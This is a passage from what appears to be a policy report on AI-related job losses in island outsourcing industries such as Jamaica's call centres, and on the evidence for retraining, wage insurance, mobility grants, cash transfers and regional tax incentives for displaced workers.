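Epstein, who became the association's president in 2026, says AI caused none of the losses. He and Sinclair blame Hurricane Melissa, which struck in October 2025, a shortage of workers, low productivity and rising costs. Page thinks AI is causing the squeeze and that industry leaders have good reason to play this down, because they need to reassure investors and clients. Williams blames AI, local costs and American companies moving work back to the United States.

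Each explanation should produce different evidence. Ibex, a global outsourcing company that once called itself Jamaica's largest, provides one useful record. *Large BPO firm closes two contact centres in Jamaica* (Stabroek News, 2024) reported on its accounts for the year to June 2024.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Melissa | Losses start in October 2025 and reverse after repairs | Ibex cut about 1,600 Jamaican workstations more than a year earlier |
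| Shortage of workers | Vacancies stay open, and staff leave for other jobs | Total employment in Jamaica fell in the year to January 2026 |
| Costs and competition | The same work reappears in cheaper countries | Some contracts moved to Guatemala, Colombia and the Philippines |
| Work returning to the US | The same work reappears in the US | Ibex's American workstations fell by 58% |
| AI | Clients need fewer human agents in all locations combined | Ibex's workstations worldwide fell by 12%, but its revenue by only 3% |

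The hurricane came just as companies were about to hire for the Christmas season, and some clients moved their work abroad. But if Page and Williams counted the same workers, at least 7,000 of the 12,000 or more job losses happened in years other than the year of the hurricane, probably earlier ones. Ibex had closed two of its six Jamaican centres by June 2024.

The shortage of workers is a weaker explanation than it looks. Jamaica's unemployment rate was only 3.6% in January 2026, but NCB Capital Markets' *Hurricane Melissa Warps Labour Market* explains that it fell largely because fewer people were looking for work. The labour force had shrunk by 2.24% in a year, to 1,441,000, which together with the unemployment rates implies that about 30,000 fewer people had jobs. Storm damage surely caused part of that fall, but low unemployment still doesn't show that laid-off agents found other work.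 An industry that has just shed thousands of trained agents should also find recruiting easier.

There is better evidence for costs as a cause. Epstein says that seasonal work for online shops went to cheaper countries, and that the Jamaican dollar has lost value more slowly since 2022 than in the previous decade, which makes Jamaican workers more expensive for American clients. In the year that Ibex cut its Jamaican workstations by 29%, its revenue from cheaper, more distant countries such as Pakistan and the Philippines grew by 10%.

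Costs and AI can both affect the same contract. Suppose an American retailer used 1,000 agents in Jamaica in 2023 and now uses 700 in Guatemala. Costs explain why the jobs moved, but AI may explain why there are 300 fewer. Page's argument is close to this, but her evidence is indirect and doesn't show what happened to any Jamaican contract. She cites a forecast that AI would save call centres US$80 billion in labour costs worldwide by 2026, and a survey in which the share of customer-service organisations using AI agents rose from 39% to 66% in a year.

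Ibex's figures are also ambiguous. The company said that inflation and generative AI had made clients weigh their options, and it launched its own AI product in January 2024. Its workstations fell faster than its revenue, as we would expect if software were doing more of the work. But the number of workstations can also fall when agents share desks or work from home, and Ibex did not say how many staff it had lost in Jamaica.

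Earnings per worker don't settle the question either. They should rise if software is taking over the simplest calls. The industry's own figures show a rise, with jobs down by a third and earnings down by only 10%, though over different periods. The government's figures show a fall in spending per worker, because the industry's spending fell by 22% while it lost roughly a tenth of its jobs. The best evidence would be clients' own records of how many queries they received before and after the cuts, how many of those software resolved, and where the people who handled the rest worked.

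### Outsourcing in places without a hurricane

The Philippines, Jamaica's largest competitor in this industry, is still adding jobs. Its call centres and related services employed 1.62 million people in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, and Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026) gives a forecast of 1.73 million for 2026. The wider outsourcing industry has about 1.9 million workers. Some of the new offices are far from Manila, including one in Bohol, an island province about 630 km away (Ammachchi, *The Philippine Paradox*, 2026).

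However, the industry's employment growth slowed from 8.2% in 2023 to about 4% in 2025, and the industry association expects 3.6% in 2026. The association had aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028 but now expects 1.85–2.14 million, and the lower figure is below current employment.

The association's president blames AI, slower investment and stronger competition from other countries, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, argues in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the lower forecast seems partly to correct an overly ambitious target. Reaching the original target would have taken growth of about 9.6% a year. The new best case would take about 4%, close to the recent rate.

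Revenue should keep rising even if the number of jobs doesn't. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) gives a forecast of US$43.3–50.5 billion for 2028, up from US$40 billion in 2025. Revenue per worker would rise from about US$21,000 to US$23,500, or 11–12% in three years. That is a little less than the 15% gain from an AI assistant in the call-centre study described earlier. The forecast fits an industry in which AI helps agents without replacing most of them, though a shift to more expensive services would also raise revenue per worker.

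Fiji's small, growing outsourcing industry employs more than 9,500 people and aims for 15,000 by 2030, according to The Fiji Times' *Outsourcing industry targets 15,000 jobs and $465m in revenue by 2030*. About 80% of the workers are young, according to FBC News' *About 6000 new jobs expected in outsourcing by 2030* (2026). Reaching the target would take growth of about 12% a year, and the industry had initially hoped for more. The target shows that employers in Fiji still expect to hire, but it is an ambition, and the Philippine association has just had to cut a similar target.

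Belize may depend on outsourcing more than Jamaica does. Greater Belize Media's *9,000 Belizeans, Mostly Youth and Women, Work at Call Centres* reported more than 9,000 direct jobs at 17 companies. That is about 5% of everyone in work, compared with about 3% for Jamaica's 40,000 jobs. The Statistical Institute of Belize's *Labour Force Survey* (2026) found that employment fell by 12,611 in the year to April 2026, to 166,894, while unemployment was only 1.9%. As in Jamaica, people left the labour force. The share of workers in property and business services, a category that probably includes call centres, fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, a loss of about 4,200 jobs, or a third of the total fall in employment.

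These figures are weak evidence of call-centre losses, because the same survey found about 560 more clerical workers than a year earlier, and many call-centre agents should count as clerks. The business-services share was also 9.8% in September 2025, so it can move a lot from one survey to the next. Belize has also been losing workers for longer. The Reporter's *WHERE HAVE THE WORKERS GONE?* (2026) calculates a fall of 23,143, or 12.2%, since April 2023.

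A call center closure in the Belizean town of Dangriga shows how exposed a small place can be to job losses even when AI is not the cause. The Ready Call Center closed after ten months because another company had taken it over, according to Greater Belize Media's *Dangriga Residents Seek Work in Belmopan Following Ready Call Closing*. The closure left hundreds of people in the country's highest-unemployment district looking for work. The government promised a replacement, but none had opened, and residents went to look for work in the capital.

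American politics could threaten all these places. Two bills in Congress would make companies report plans to move call-centre work abroad and would cut off federal grants and contracts to companies that moved it. Both were still in committee in mid-2026, according to HRD (2026), a magazine for personnel managers. Belize's government was already preparing for the change in 2025, according to its press office's *GOB Prepares BPO Sector for Critical Transition* (2025). Clients may hesitate to sign new contracts even before any law passes, and the resulting drop in hiring would look much like one caused by AI.

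Jamaica's losses therefore seem to be due mainly to its high costs, and a storm made them worse. Countries that do the same kind of work with cheaper labour kept growing, which would be surprising if AI had already destroyed much of the demand for human agents. But slower growth in the Philippines suggests that AI is limiting the number of new jobs, and a high-cost location such as Jamaica would be affected first.

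### Fewer openings for young people

Studies of large economies also find that AI has affected hiring more than layoffs. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. According to The Straits Times, the gap came largely from weaker hiring, and the economists describe it as an early indicator, not proof that AI was the cause.

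The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A June assessment by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and employment or unemployment in the United States.

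A hiring freeze can shrink a call centre quickly because many agents leave every year. If a quarter resign each year and the company replaces nobody, a centre with 1,000 agents has 750 after one year and about 560 after two. Jamaica's call-centre workforce could have shrunk by a third in two years with only 18% of staff leaving each year without being replaced. The industry could have shed most of the 20,000 jobs it lost this way, with few redundancies.

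A hiring freeze on a small island is easy to miss because school-leavers who would have joined the call centre stay at home, emigrate or take casual work, and none of them counts as displaced. The unemployment rates in Jamaica and Belize would not include them if they stopped looking for work. Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* notes that nobody has published employment figures by age for Philippine outsourcing, so the pattern the Stanford economists found could exist there undetected.

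Outsourcing staff also lose their jobs when a client leaves. Ammachchi reports that former employees of TTEC, an American outsourcing company, allege it suspended at least 1,500 Philippine call-centre workers after the telecommunications company Verizon ended its contract. Philippine law lets employers suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them, so these losses may not appear in layoff figures for some time. The two patterns from earlier automation may therefore occur together. Banks in large cities may only stop hiring, as German factories did, while outsourcing companies also lay off experienced agents, as AT&T did with its operators.

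### AI compared with imports and robots

The table compares AI with the two shocks that economists have studied most closely.

| | Import competition | Industrial robots | AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Imports surged for about two decades, and job losses lasted longer | Spread over decades | Little change in national totals, but clients can cancel export contracts abruptly |
| Industries | Factory goods such as furniture, textiles and toys | Manufacturing | Office tasks in nearly every industry |
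| Workers | Factory workers, many without degrees | Factory workers, and young people who would have joined them | Young people starting office careers, and call-centre staff, mostly women |
| Places | Those making the competing goods | Those with factories that used robots | Cities in many countries, and places that do office work for them |

Jamaica shows how fast an export industry can shrink, whatever the cause. Jamaica lost 0.6–0.9 jobs per 100 working-age people, depending on the count, most of them within two or three years. By comparison, an American commuting zone whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation above average lost 0.8 manufacturing jobs per 100 working-age residents in the decade to 2010. Ibex can close a centre cheaply because it rents all its offices. Page reports that more than 245,000 square feet of large office space was available in Kingston and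 Montego Bay in 2026.

AI affects a wider range of industries than imports did, because banks, ministries and hotels all employ clerks. This spreads the losses in a large city across many employers and industries, but it helps a small exporting economy much less, because most of its exposed jobs may be in the same few call centres. AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, reports that contact centres in the Philippines provided 89% of the country's outsourcing jobs in 2024, and warns that losses there could affect growth and consumption nationwide.

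The people affected have also changed. In many of the towns economists have studied, factory closures mostly affected men, whose wives often had jobs in offices or shops. Call centres in Jamaica and Belize mostly employ women, many of them young, so a household may depend on a daughter's wages. The younger workers have many years in which to retrain, and younger Swedes lost less after a closure, although other employers in Sweden were hiring.

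### When the cities are hit too

The last row of the table matters most to islands. When imports of Chinese furniture put people out of work in Hickory, employers in Houston kept hiring, and when the cod disappeared, young Newfoundlanders could find work in the rest of Canada. Small islands also rely on emigration when jobs disappear, and many rely on the money migrants send back. If AI cuts office jobs in Auckland, Toronto and London while it closes call centres on the islands, jobs abroad and money from migrants both become less reliable just when islanders need them.

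A hiring freeze would hurt new migrants more than settled ones. A Samoan who has worked in an Auckland office for ten years may keep her job and go on sending money, but a cousin who arrives this year needs an employer with a vacancy. Remittances could therefore hold up for several years while emigration falls. Suppose an island has 2,000 migrants abroad who each send home $3,000 a year, and 600 workers on the island lose their jobs. Normally, 200 of those workers would move away and send home a total of $600,000 a year. If they can't find work abroad, the island goes without that money and has 600 people without jobs instead of 400. If 5% of the existing migrants also lose their jobs, the island loses another $300,000 a year.

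The damage to an island depends on what work its emigrants do. AI cannot pick fruit or lift a patient, and employers in ageing countries will still need people who can. An island whose people emigrate for this kind of work could still rely on emigration when jobs are lost at home, though migrants with qualifications would earn less than in office work. Displaced clerks in the host city might compete for the same jobs, however, and they would have local references and not need a visa.

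So far, the host economies look strong enough to absorb migrants. The Canadian results are encouraging for Caribbean migrants, and even the American gap for young workers is limited to certain occupations. But the studies run only to about mid-2026, and customer-service organisations have only recently adopted AI agents widely. If large cities do start to lose office jobs, islanders may be slow to leave, as Dao and colleagues found residents of the worst-hit American states were during recessions.

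### Disruption before gains

Gmyrek and colleagues argue in a study for the ILO and the World Bank that many poorer countries will see AI's disruption before its benefits, because most of the clerks it could replace are already online. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the researchers call this "small buffer, big bottlenecks". The buffer is the low share of jobs that AI could automate, and the bottlenecks are poor internet access and jobs in which AI is of little use.

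The researchers also fear a "white-collar bypass", in which software takes over office work before poorer countries have developed much of it. In Belize, call centres offer steady pay, benefits and a route to supervisory jobs, and in Jamaica they have given thousands of young people their first formal job. Closing these jobs to new workers would do lasting harm even if every current employee stayed until retirement.

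The Philippine figures fit this argument only partly. Agents there now get help from AI, and the call-centre association credits AI with part of the industry's growth in 2025. In the call-centre study, the least experienced agents gained most from the assistant. The same office can therefore see both disruption and gains, though not necessarily for the same people. The gains may go to clients as lower prices and to companies as more revenue per worker. In October 2026, Jamaican industry leaders were confident of returning to US$1 billion a year with a smaller workforce, provided companies adopted AI and moved into higher-value work (Hines, 2026, *BPO leaders bullish despite decline in employment numbers*).

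Demombynes and colleagues are more hopeful about timing because they expect slow adoption to give poorer countries years to prepare. Both views can be right about different parts of the same island's economy. The ILO recommends better internet access, training and stronger social protection. Better internet access would bring the gains from AI to a village shop or district clinic sooner, but it would not delay job losses at a call centre.

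## Which help for displaced workers raised employment or earnings

Governments help displaced workers by replacing their lost income, getting them into jobs nearby or helping them move to jobs elsewhere. Many programmes, such as Newfoundland's TAGS, combine these aims and can succeed at one while failing at another. Evaluators mostly measure employment and earnings, so payments that kept a 60-year-old plant worker in her home look like a failure if she never worked again.

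### Retraining with income support

The United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1974 for people who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. They typically got about $10,000 a year for two years of training and $15,000 a year in extended unemployment insurance while they studied. People with TAA later earned $964 a year less than displaced workers whose applications had failed. This may not mean that TAA did harm, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, those who qualified may have come from industries in steeper decline.

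*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used a fairer comparison. The Department of Labor assigned each group's application to an investigator more or less by chance, and some investigators were more lenient than others, so two similar groups from the same industry could get different decisions by luck. Being assigned an investigator whose approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a group's chance of approval by about 6 points. If, for example, workers assigned to that investigator went on to earn an average of $300 a year more, the gain for each worker approved because of the assignment would be $300 ÷ 0.06, or $5,000 a year.

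Hyman followed about 300,000 workers. Those with Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more than similar workers without it. About two-thirds of the gain came from being in work more of the time and a third from higher pay. The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, but it did not shrink in states where training lasted longer. Hyman suspects that shorter courses taught skills that soon went out of date. That risk is probably greater for people who retrain for office work that AI is changing.

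An earlier official evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), matched TAA participants with similar people who claimed only unemployment insurance and found little benefit. Hyman notes that the participants had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many finished their courses during the Great Recession, when the comparison group had already had time to find work. The matching may also have missed differences between the two groups, a problem Hyman's design handles better. Still, both results fit the idea that training helps only if employers are hiring when it ends.

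Trade Adjustment Assistance did not cover people who lost their jobs to software. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring a similar program for workers displaced by automation. Officials would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, which could be even harder than identifying those caused by trade. In Jamaica, industry leaders and newspaper columnists disagree about AI's role in layoffs across a whole industry.

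### Topping up pay in a worse job

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Under TAA, workers aged 50 or over could choose it instead of training, and it covered up to half the difference for up to two years. A clerk who had earned $800 a week and took a hotel job at $500 would get up to an extra $150 a week.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could lead some people to stop working. To remove this effect, the paper made the same comparison among workers whose TAA applications had failed and who could not get wage insurance at any age.

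Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The difference faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the top-ups. That was about a quarter more than the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify. The gain came mostly from finding work sooner. Eligible workers did not end up in worse jobs, and they were no more likely to change industry or move away. The government saved money overall because it paid less unemployment insurance and collected more tax.

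Two earlier schemes achieved much less, and their rules probably explain why. A Canadian trial covered 75% of the difference in pay but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not. In Germany, workers had to apply before they started the new job, and few did. An island government could avoid both rules, but if it has no unemployment insurance, it might not recover its costs as the American government did, because it would not save on benefits when people go back to work sooner.

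Wage insurance suits older clerks, who would probably gain little from moving and have few working years left to use new skills. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, found that wage insurance and TAA training may have had similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

### Training for jobs that employers need to fill

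Sector training prepares people for jobs that employers are trying to fill. An organisation asks local employers in a growing industry what skills they lack, selects applicants likely to finish the course, and trains them for a recognised certificate. It also helps trainees with problems such as childcare and stays in touch after they start work.

Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four American evaluations covering eight programmes and 6,465 people. Each evaluation admitted some qualified applicants by lottery and compared them with those who lost. In the year after training, the winners earned 14–39% more. Older training programmes often lost their effect after a few years, but in the evaluations that followed people for longer, these gains lasted:

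| Programme | Typical training | Earnings gain in the latest year | Years since the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (New York, Tulsa and north-east Ohio) | A few weeks to several months | 12% | About 6 |
| Year Up (young adults in several cities) | Six months in class, then a six-month internship | 34% | 5 |
| Project Quest (San Antonio) | One to three years at a community college | 15% | 11 |

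Most of the lasting gain came from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. One WorkAdvance provider, Per Scholas, trained people in New York for computer work at a net cost of $4,459 each and raised their earnings by $28,661 over five years. Another, St. Nick's Alliance, trained people for pest control and environmental clean-up, which paid no more than the jobs they could have got anyway, and their earnings hardly rose. Three later health care programmes also produced no detectable gain within three years. They had aimed at lower-paid jobs, and applicants who lost the lottery for places got almost as much training elsewhere.

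It would be hard to copy these results on an island. The programmes ran mostly in cities and chose motivated applicants, most of whom were poor rather than recently laid off. The largest gains came from training in computing, business and finance, and AI can now do much more of that work. Nursing is a safer choice, and Project Quest's health-care students gained for more than a decade. But if an island's clinics hire only five nurses a year, a class of 20 would fill four years of vacancies. A small island would do better to buy places at a college elsewhere or use online courses, although Katz and colleagues did not yet know whether online versions worked as well.

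### Help with job search, before and after the layoff

Most governments offer cheaper help, such as interview practice, advice and lists of vacancies, and often threaten to cut people's benefits if they do not look for work. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combines 857 estimates from 207 evaluations of job-search help, training and subsidised jobs. On average, these programmes raised participants' employment rate by 1–3 percentage points in the first year after a programme ended, 3–5 points in the second and 5–12 points after that.

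Job-search help has about the same effect in the short and long term, while the effects of training and subsidised private-sector jobs tend to grow over time. Subsidised public-sector jobs had little or no effect on later employment, and sometimes reduced it. On islands, the government is often the easiest employer to expand, and temporary council work may be a good way to replace income and keep services running, but it rarely leads to another job.

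Programmes of all kinds helped older workers and young people less than they helped others. Shocks in isolated places have hurt these groups most, since Newfoundland's plant workers were often over 40 and AI appears to be closing entry-level jobs. Most of the evaluations come from Europe and other rich countries, and they cannot show whether participants took jobs that would have gone to other people.

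In Sweden, unions and employers have set up job security councils, which cover most employees and start advising people as soon as they receive notice. *Early counselling of displaced workers* (Andersson, 2018) describes this help as earlier and better adapted to each person than ordinary public programmes. TUAC's *The Swedish job security councils* reports that one council placed 88% of its laid-off workers in new jobs in 2016, though many of them would have found work without the council.

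The argument for starting early depends more on how easily officials can identify the people at risk. Older, less educated workers lost most in Athey and colleagues' data, and SNS's *Structural transformation of the Swedish labor market* (2023) also points to people caught in layoffs that are large relative to the local labour market. Almost any large layoff at a call centre that employs 7% of an island's workers would meet that condition. Its staff could take courses and apply for jobs while still being paid, and relatives abroad could start looking for openings.

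If AI mostly reduces hiring, programmes that require a layoff will miss many of the people it affects, because school-leavers who are never hired cannot claim wage insurance or help from a job security council. They can still use sector training and ordinary job-search help.

### When few employers are hiring

A common objection is that training and advice do not create vacancies. If an island has 50 vacancies and 500 people looking for work, better training changes who gets the 50 jobs. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment by Bruno Crépon and colleagues in which young people who got job-search help found work partly at the expense of other jobseekers. This effect was substantial where unemployment was high but not where it was low.

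Other studies compared results in strong and weak labour markets, and most do not support the objection in its simplest form.

| Help | Comparison | Result where jobs were scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| TAA training and income support | Counties with unemployment above and below the median | Earnings gains almost twice as large |
| Wage insurance | Places with high and low unemployment | No detectable difference |
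| Training, job-search help and subsidised jobs | Recessions and better times | Larger effects, particularly in short downturns |

In the high-unemployment counties, TAA made people about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone, compared with a usual rate of 26%, and 28 points more likely to change industry. The earnings gains closely followed those of the people who moved, though movers may have differed from stayers in other ways. Training therefore seems to have worked in high-unemployment places largely because it helped people leave them. This fits what happened in Newfoundland, where trained plant workers who stayed near home found little use for their courses.

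Wage insurance did not depend on people moving away, and it can help in a thin labour market because it makes more of the existing vacancies worth taking. On the island with 100 vacancies a month, only one every two months suits a payroll clerk. If 20 of the 100 are hotel and shop jobs that the clerk could do for less pay, 20 laid-off clerks could in principle all find work within a month. But if 750 call-centre workers lost their jobs at once, it would take more than three years for them all to find work at 20 vacancies a month, even if nobody else applied. Hyman and colleagues also warn that their results might change if a scheme covered a much larger share of displaced workers.

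Training may work better in recessions because trainees give up less pay when jobs are scarce. Heinrich and Mueser (2016) note that this belief is common but had little American evidence to support it. Recessions also end, and trainees then compete for jobs in a recovering economy, but an island that has lost its main employer may not recover.

Evidence from Sweden suggests that generous help for displaced workers can work. When a shipyard in the western town of Uddevalla closed in 1985, and after mines in northern Sweden had cut jobs in 1983, the government gave the workers help that other displaced people did not get. *Long‐term effects of public policy for displaced workers in Sweden* found that by 1999 they had higher employment and earnings than Swedes who had lost their jobs in plant closures in 1987–88. The comparison is imperfect because the second group lived in other places and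 had less time to settle into new work before Sweden's severe recession of the early 1990s. The mines also stayed open with fewer workers, whereas AI might close an island's call centre altogether.

### Paying people to move

If retraining works partly by helping people leave, a government could pay for the move instead. Germany does this for unemployed people who find a job that would require commuting more than two and a half hours a day. In the mid-2000s it paid up to €4,500 towards moving costs, or up to €260 a month for six months towards a second home near the new job. The average grant cost €1,177, compared with €6,420 for a vocational course.

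Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt (2015), in *The Return to Labor Market Mobility*, studied men who became unemployed in 2005 and 2006. Local employment offices decide how much of their budget to spend on mobility grants, so similar people had different chances of hearing about the grant and getting one. The study used this variation to estimate the grant's effect on people who moved because of it. The grant raised their first wage by 25% and made them 24 percentage points more likely to have a job two years later. They also ranked higher among local earners in their new region than they would have at home, so the gain didn't come only from moving to places with higher pay.

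The same researchers later found that promoting such grants widely can reduce employment and earnings. In *The Intended and Unintended Effects of Promoting Labor Market Mobility*, Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt (2022) compared jobseekers on either side of the borders between employment-office districts. Where offices promoted mobility help more, people applied for more jobs far away but fewer local ones, and fewer jobs overall. Doubling the share of people who got such help, from 5% to 10%, reduced employment and earnings by 3–5% over two years. The losses were among people who were unlikely to move but spent time looking for distant jobs.

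The 2022 study also questions the method behind the 2015 estimate, which is valid only if an office's enthusiasm for mobility grants affects people solely through the grants. The study found that this enthusiasm also changes how everyone searches for work and what their advisers do. The grants probably still helped people who wanted to move, but the 24-point gain is less certain than it looks.

On an island with almost no suitable vacancies, people would lose less by putting less effort into looking for local jobs. A better design would offer the grant, and an adviser who knows the distant labour market, to those who want to leave, without urging everyone to look elsewhere. Help paying for a second home may suit many islanders better than help with moving costs. A parent could work on the mainland during the week while the family kept its house and spent much of the wage on the island. Barreto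 and colleagues report that Austria pays up to €400 a month for this.

Such grants help only people who already have the right to work where the jobs are. The German grants were also small, and fewer than 1% of people who became unemployed received one for relocation.

### Cash for everyone

Some displaced workers will neither find a local job nor move, so they will need income. TAGS replaced income only for people who had lost a particular job, which gave them a reason to wait for that job to return. Paying everyone avoids this problem because people keep the money whether or not they work.

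Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that followed a similar path before the payments began. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Jones and Marinescu think that some people chose to work less, but that residents' extra spending created enough jobs in shops and services to make up for it. The figures are for the whole state, so the effects in its most remote villages could be different.

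A dividend can protect local shops after a closure better than it protects the people who lost their jobs. Suppose an island of 20,000 people loses 750 call-centre jobs that each paid $12,000 a year, or $9 million in total. Paying every resident $450 a year would put the same amount back into the economy, but a family of four that had lost one of those jobs would get only $1,800, or 15% of the lost wage. Paying the 750 workers half of their old wage would cost half as much and give each of them $6,000, but it would not help the school-leavers the call centre would have hired.

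Alaska's dividend was funded by selling oil to the rest of the world. If an island taxed its own residents to pay a dividend, the taxes would reduce spending in its shops by roughly as much as the payments increased it.

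## Which regional programmes brought jobs to weak or remote places

Place-based policies help an area instead of individual workers, for example by making it cheaper to hire people there or by moving public offices in. Few have been tried in places as small and remote as an island, and fewer have been evaluated fairly. Norway offers the best evidence because it made hiring cheaper in remote regions for about 30 years and then had to stop.

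### Cheaper hiring in remote Norway

From the 1970s, Norwegian employers paid less payroll tax, a tax on wages that funds pensions and benefits, for workers who lived in remote areas. The rate ranged from 14.1% in central areas to zero in the far north. In 1999, the body that enforces the trade rules Norway shares with the EU ruled that the lower rates broke those rules, and Norway raised most of them between 2004 and 2006. Local economic conditions did not prompt the increases, which makes them a good test of how the tax affects jobs.

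Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner (2018), in *Do Place-Based Tax Incentives Create Jobs?*, compared 45 commuting zones, leaving out Oslo. The tax rose by an average of 5.9 percentage points in the most affected zones and by one point elsewhere. Employment had grown at a similar pace in both groups before the change, but three years later it was about 6% lower in the most affected zones. Each extra percentage point of tax reduced private-sector employment by 1.37%.

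Only 7% of the fall came from people moving to other regions, while 28% came from people switching to public-sector jobs or self-employment nearby. Nearly all the rest came from people becoming unemployed or leaving the labour force.

Employers cut jobs because they could not easily cut pay. Unions and employers in Norway negotiate wage rises nationally, and the tax increase had only a small and uncertain effect on local wages. In Chile and the United States, where fewer workers belong to unions, earlier studies found that wages adjusted by the full amount of a payroll tax change. On an island with weak unions, lower payroll taxes might therefore raise pay without creating many jobs.

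These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose a region has 10,000 private-sector jobs, 7,000 of them in firms large enough to be affected, as in Norway. One point of tax relief for those firms costs up to 70 average wages a year (1% of 7,000) and supports 137 jobs, or about half a wage per job. If 28% of those workers would otherwise have found other work nearby, the cost rises to about 0.7 of a wage per extra person employed. Savings on benefits and extra income tax would reduce it.

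At the Norwegian rate, an island with 6,000 private-sector jobs would gain about 82 jobs for each percentage point cut from its employer payroll tax, so replacing 750 lost call-centre jobs would take a cut of about nine points. Many small states charge employers less than that to begin with, so they would have to pay a wage subsidy instead. The relief would also have to be permanent. Norway's remote employers had paid lower rates for decades, yet many of the jobs disappeared within three years of the increase. Norway restored the lower rates in 2007, after the period that Ku and colleagues studied, so their results do not show whether the jobs came back.

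### Paying people to live in the far north

In 1990 Norway created a special zone covering Finnmark, its northernmost county, and seven municipalities in neighbouring Troms. The fishing industry there was in crisis. The zone had no payroll tax, and residents paid less income tax, were exempt from the usual electricity tax, and had part of their student loans written off each year.

*Forsterket virkemiddelordning for økt nærings- og demografisk vekst i Finnmark* (Borge and Falch, 2025), a report for the county government, describes the most thorough evaluation, published by the consultancy Vista Analyse in 2022. Vista found that the zone's population grew by about 3% relative to nearby parts of Troms, but that the gain had disappeared after about five years. A larger loan write-off, introduced in 2005, attracted only people under 30, and that effect was gone after about ten years. An extra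 write-off for teachers had no detectable effect. The comparison area was small, and the method is better at finding short-term effects than lasting ones.

Inflation probably explains part of the fading, because the special tax deduction stayed at about NOK 15,000 for three decades and lost nearly half its real value. Other policies can also cancel a regional advantage. The zone got free nursery places in 2023, but a year later the government cut nursery fees sharply in the rest of the country. The Local, a news site, quotes Håkon Vennemo of Vista as saying people no longer notice the incentives. The zone had 94,000 people in 1990 and has lost about 1,200 since.

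A small loss may still be better than what would have happened otherwise. Between 1980 and 2023, the population fell by 6.8% in Norrbotten, in northern Sweden, and by 9.5% in Finnish Lapland. According to *The striking similiarities* (2018), Norway spent about NOK 12 billion on regional policy in its north in 2016, while Sweden spent about NOK 0.3 billion on its north through EU funds. The Swedish figure leaves out national measures such as payroll-tax relief, so the true gap is smaller. The three regions also differ in many ways, so comparing their populations cannot show what the Norwegian money achieved.

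Experts disagree about what to do next. Borge and Falch want much lower income tax and double child benefit for the zone, because families with school-age children are the least likely to move away. They would abolish the student-loan write-off, arguing that it attracts new graduates who soon leave. The Institute of Transport Economics (2026), a Norwegian research body, points out that Vista found the write-off more effective than lower tax. The write-off has since grown. The maximum is NOK 60,000 a year, according to *Do you live in Finnmark or Nord-Troms* from Lånekassen, the state student-loan agency.

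The Institute of Transport Economics also modelled how large a tax cut would keep the zone's labour force steady. Without new measures, the labour force would shrink from 49,393 in 2025 to 46,976 in 2050. Preventing this would take a cut of about 70% in the tax on ordinary income, worth about NOK 125,000 a year to a typical couple with children. Abolishing that tax would add fewer than 1,000 workers to today's number.

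Tax cuts for residents cost so much because everyone who already lives there gets them. If each worker saved half as much as that couple, a 70% cut would cost about NOK 3.1 billion a year and bring 2,405 more workers than no cut would. That is about NOK 1.3 million a year for each extra worker, more than twice the average wage, although the newcomers would pay other taxes.

Unlike an island that has lost its call centre, Norway's far north is now short of workers. Unemployment in Finnmark is about the same as in the rest of the country, and employers struggle to fill vacancies, so payroll relief would do less there now than it did elsewhere in 2004. But a remote place that is short of workers can take in people who lose office jobs, if the vacancies suit them.

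### Regional agencies and their own figures

Since 1965 Scotland has had a public agency for its thinly populated north and west, now called Highlands and Islands Enterprise (HIE). It gives firms grants and advice, builds business premises and helps pay for broadband. In 1984 a minister told Parliament that the agency estimated it had helped create 17,148 full-time-equivalent jobs in ten years and save another 6,404 (Hansard, 1984). That is a large number for the region, but the estimate does not show how many of the jobs would have existed anyway.

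Recent figures have the same weakness. Highlands and Islands Enterprise's *Over 1,200 jobs supported by HIE in 2023/24* (2024) reports approved investment of up to £56.8 million, or about £47,000 for each job created or retained. The cost per extra job is higher if some projects would have gone ahead without the money, and the agency was covering only about 13% of their total cost. Only 82 of the jobs were in areas the agency classes as fragile, the closest match for the places this report is about.

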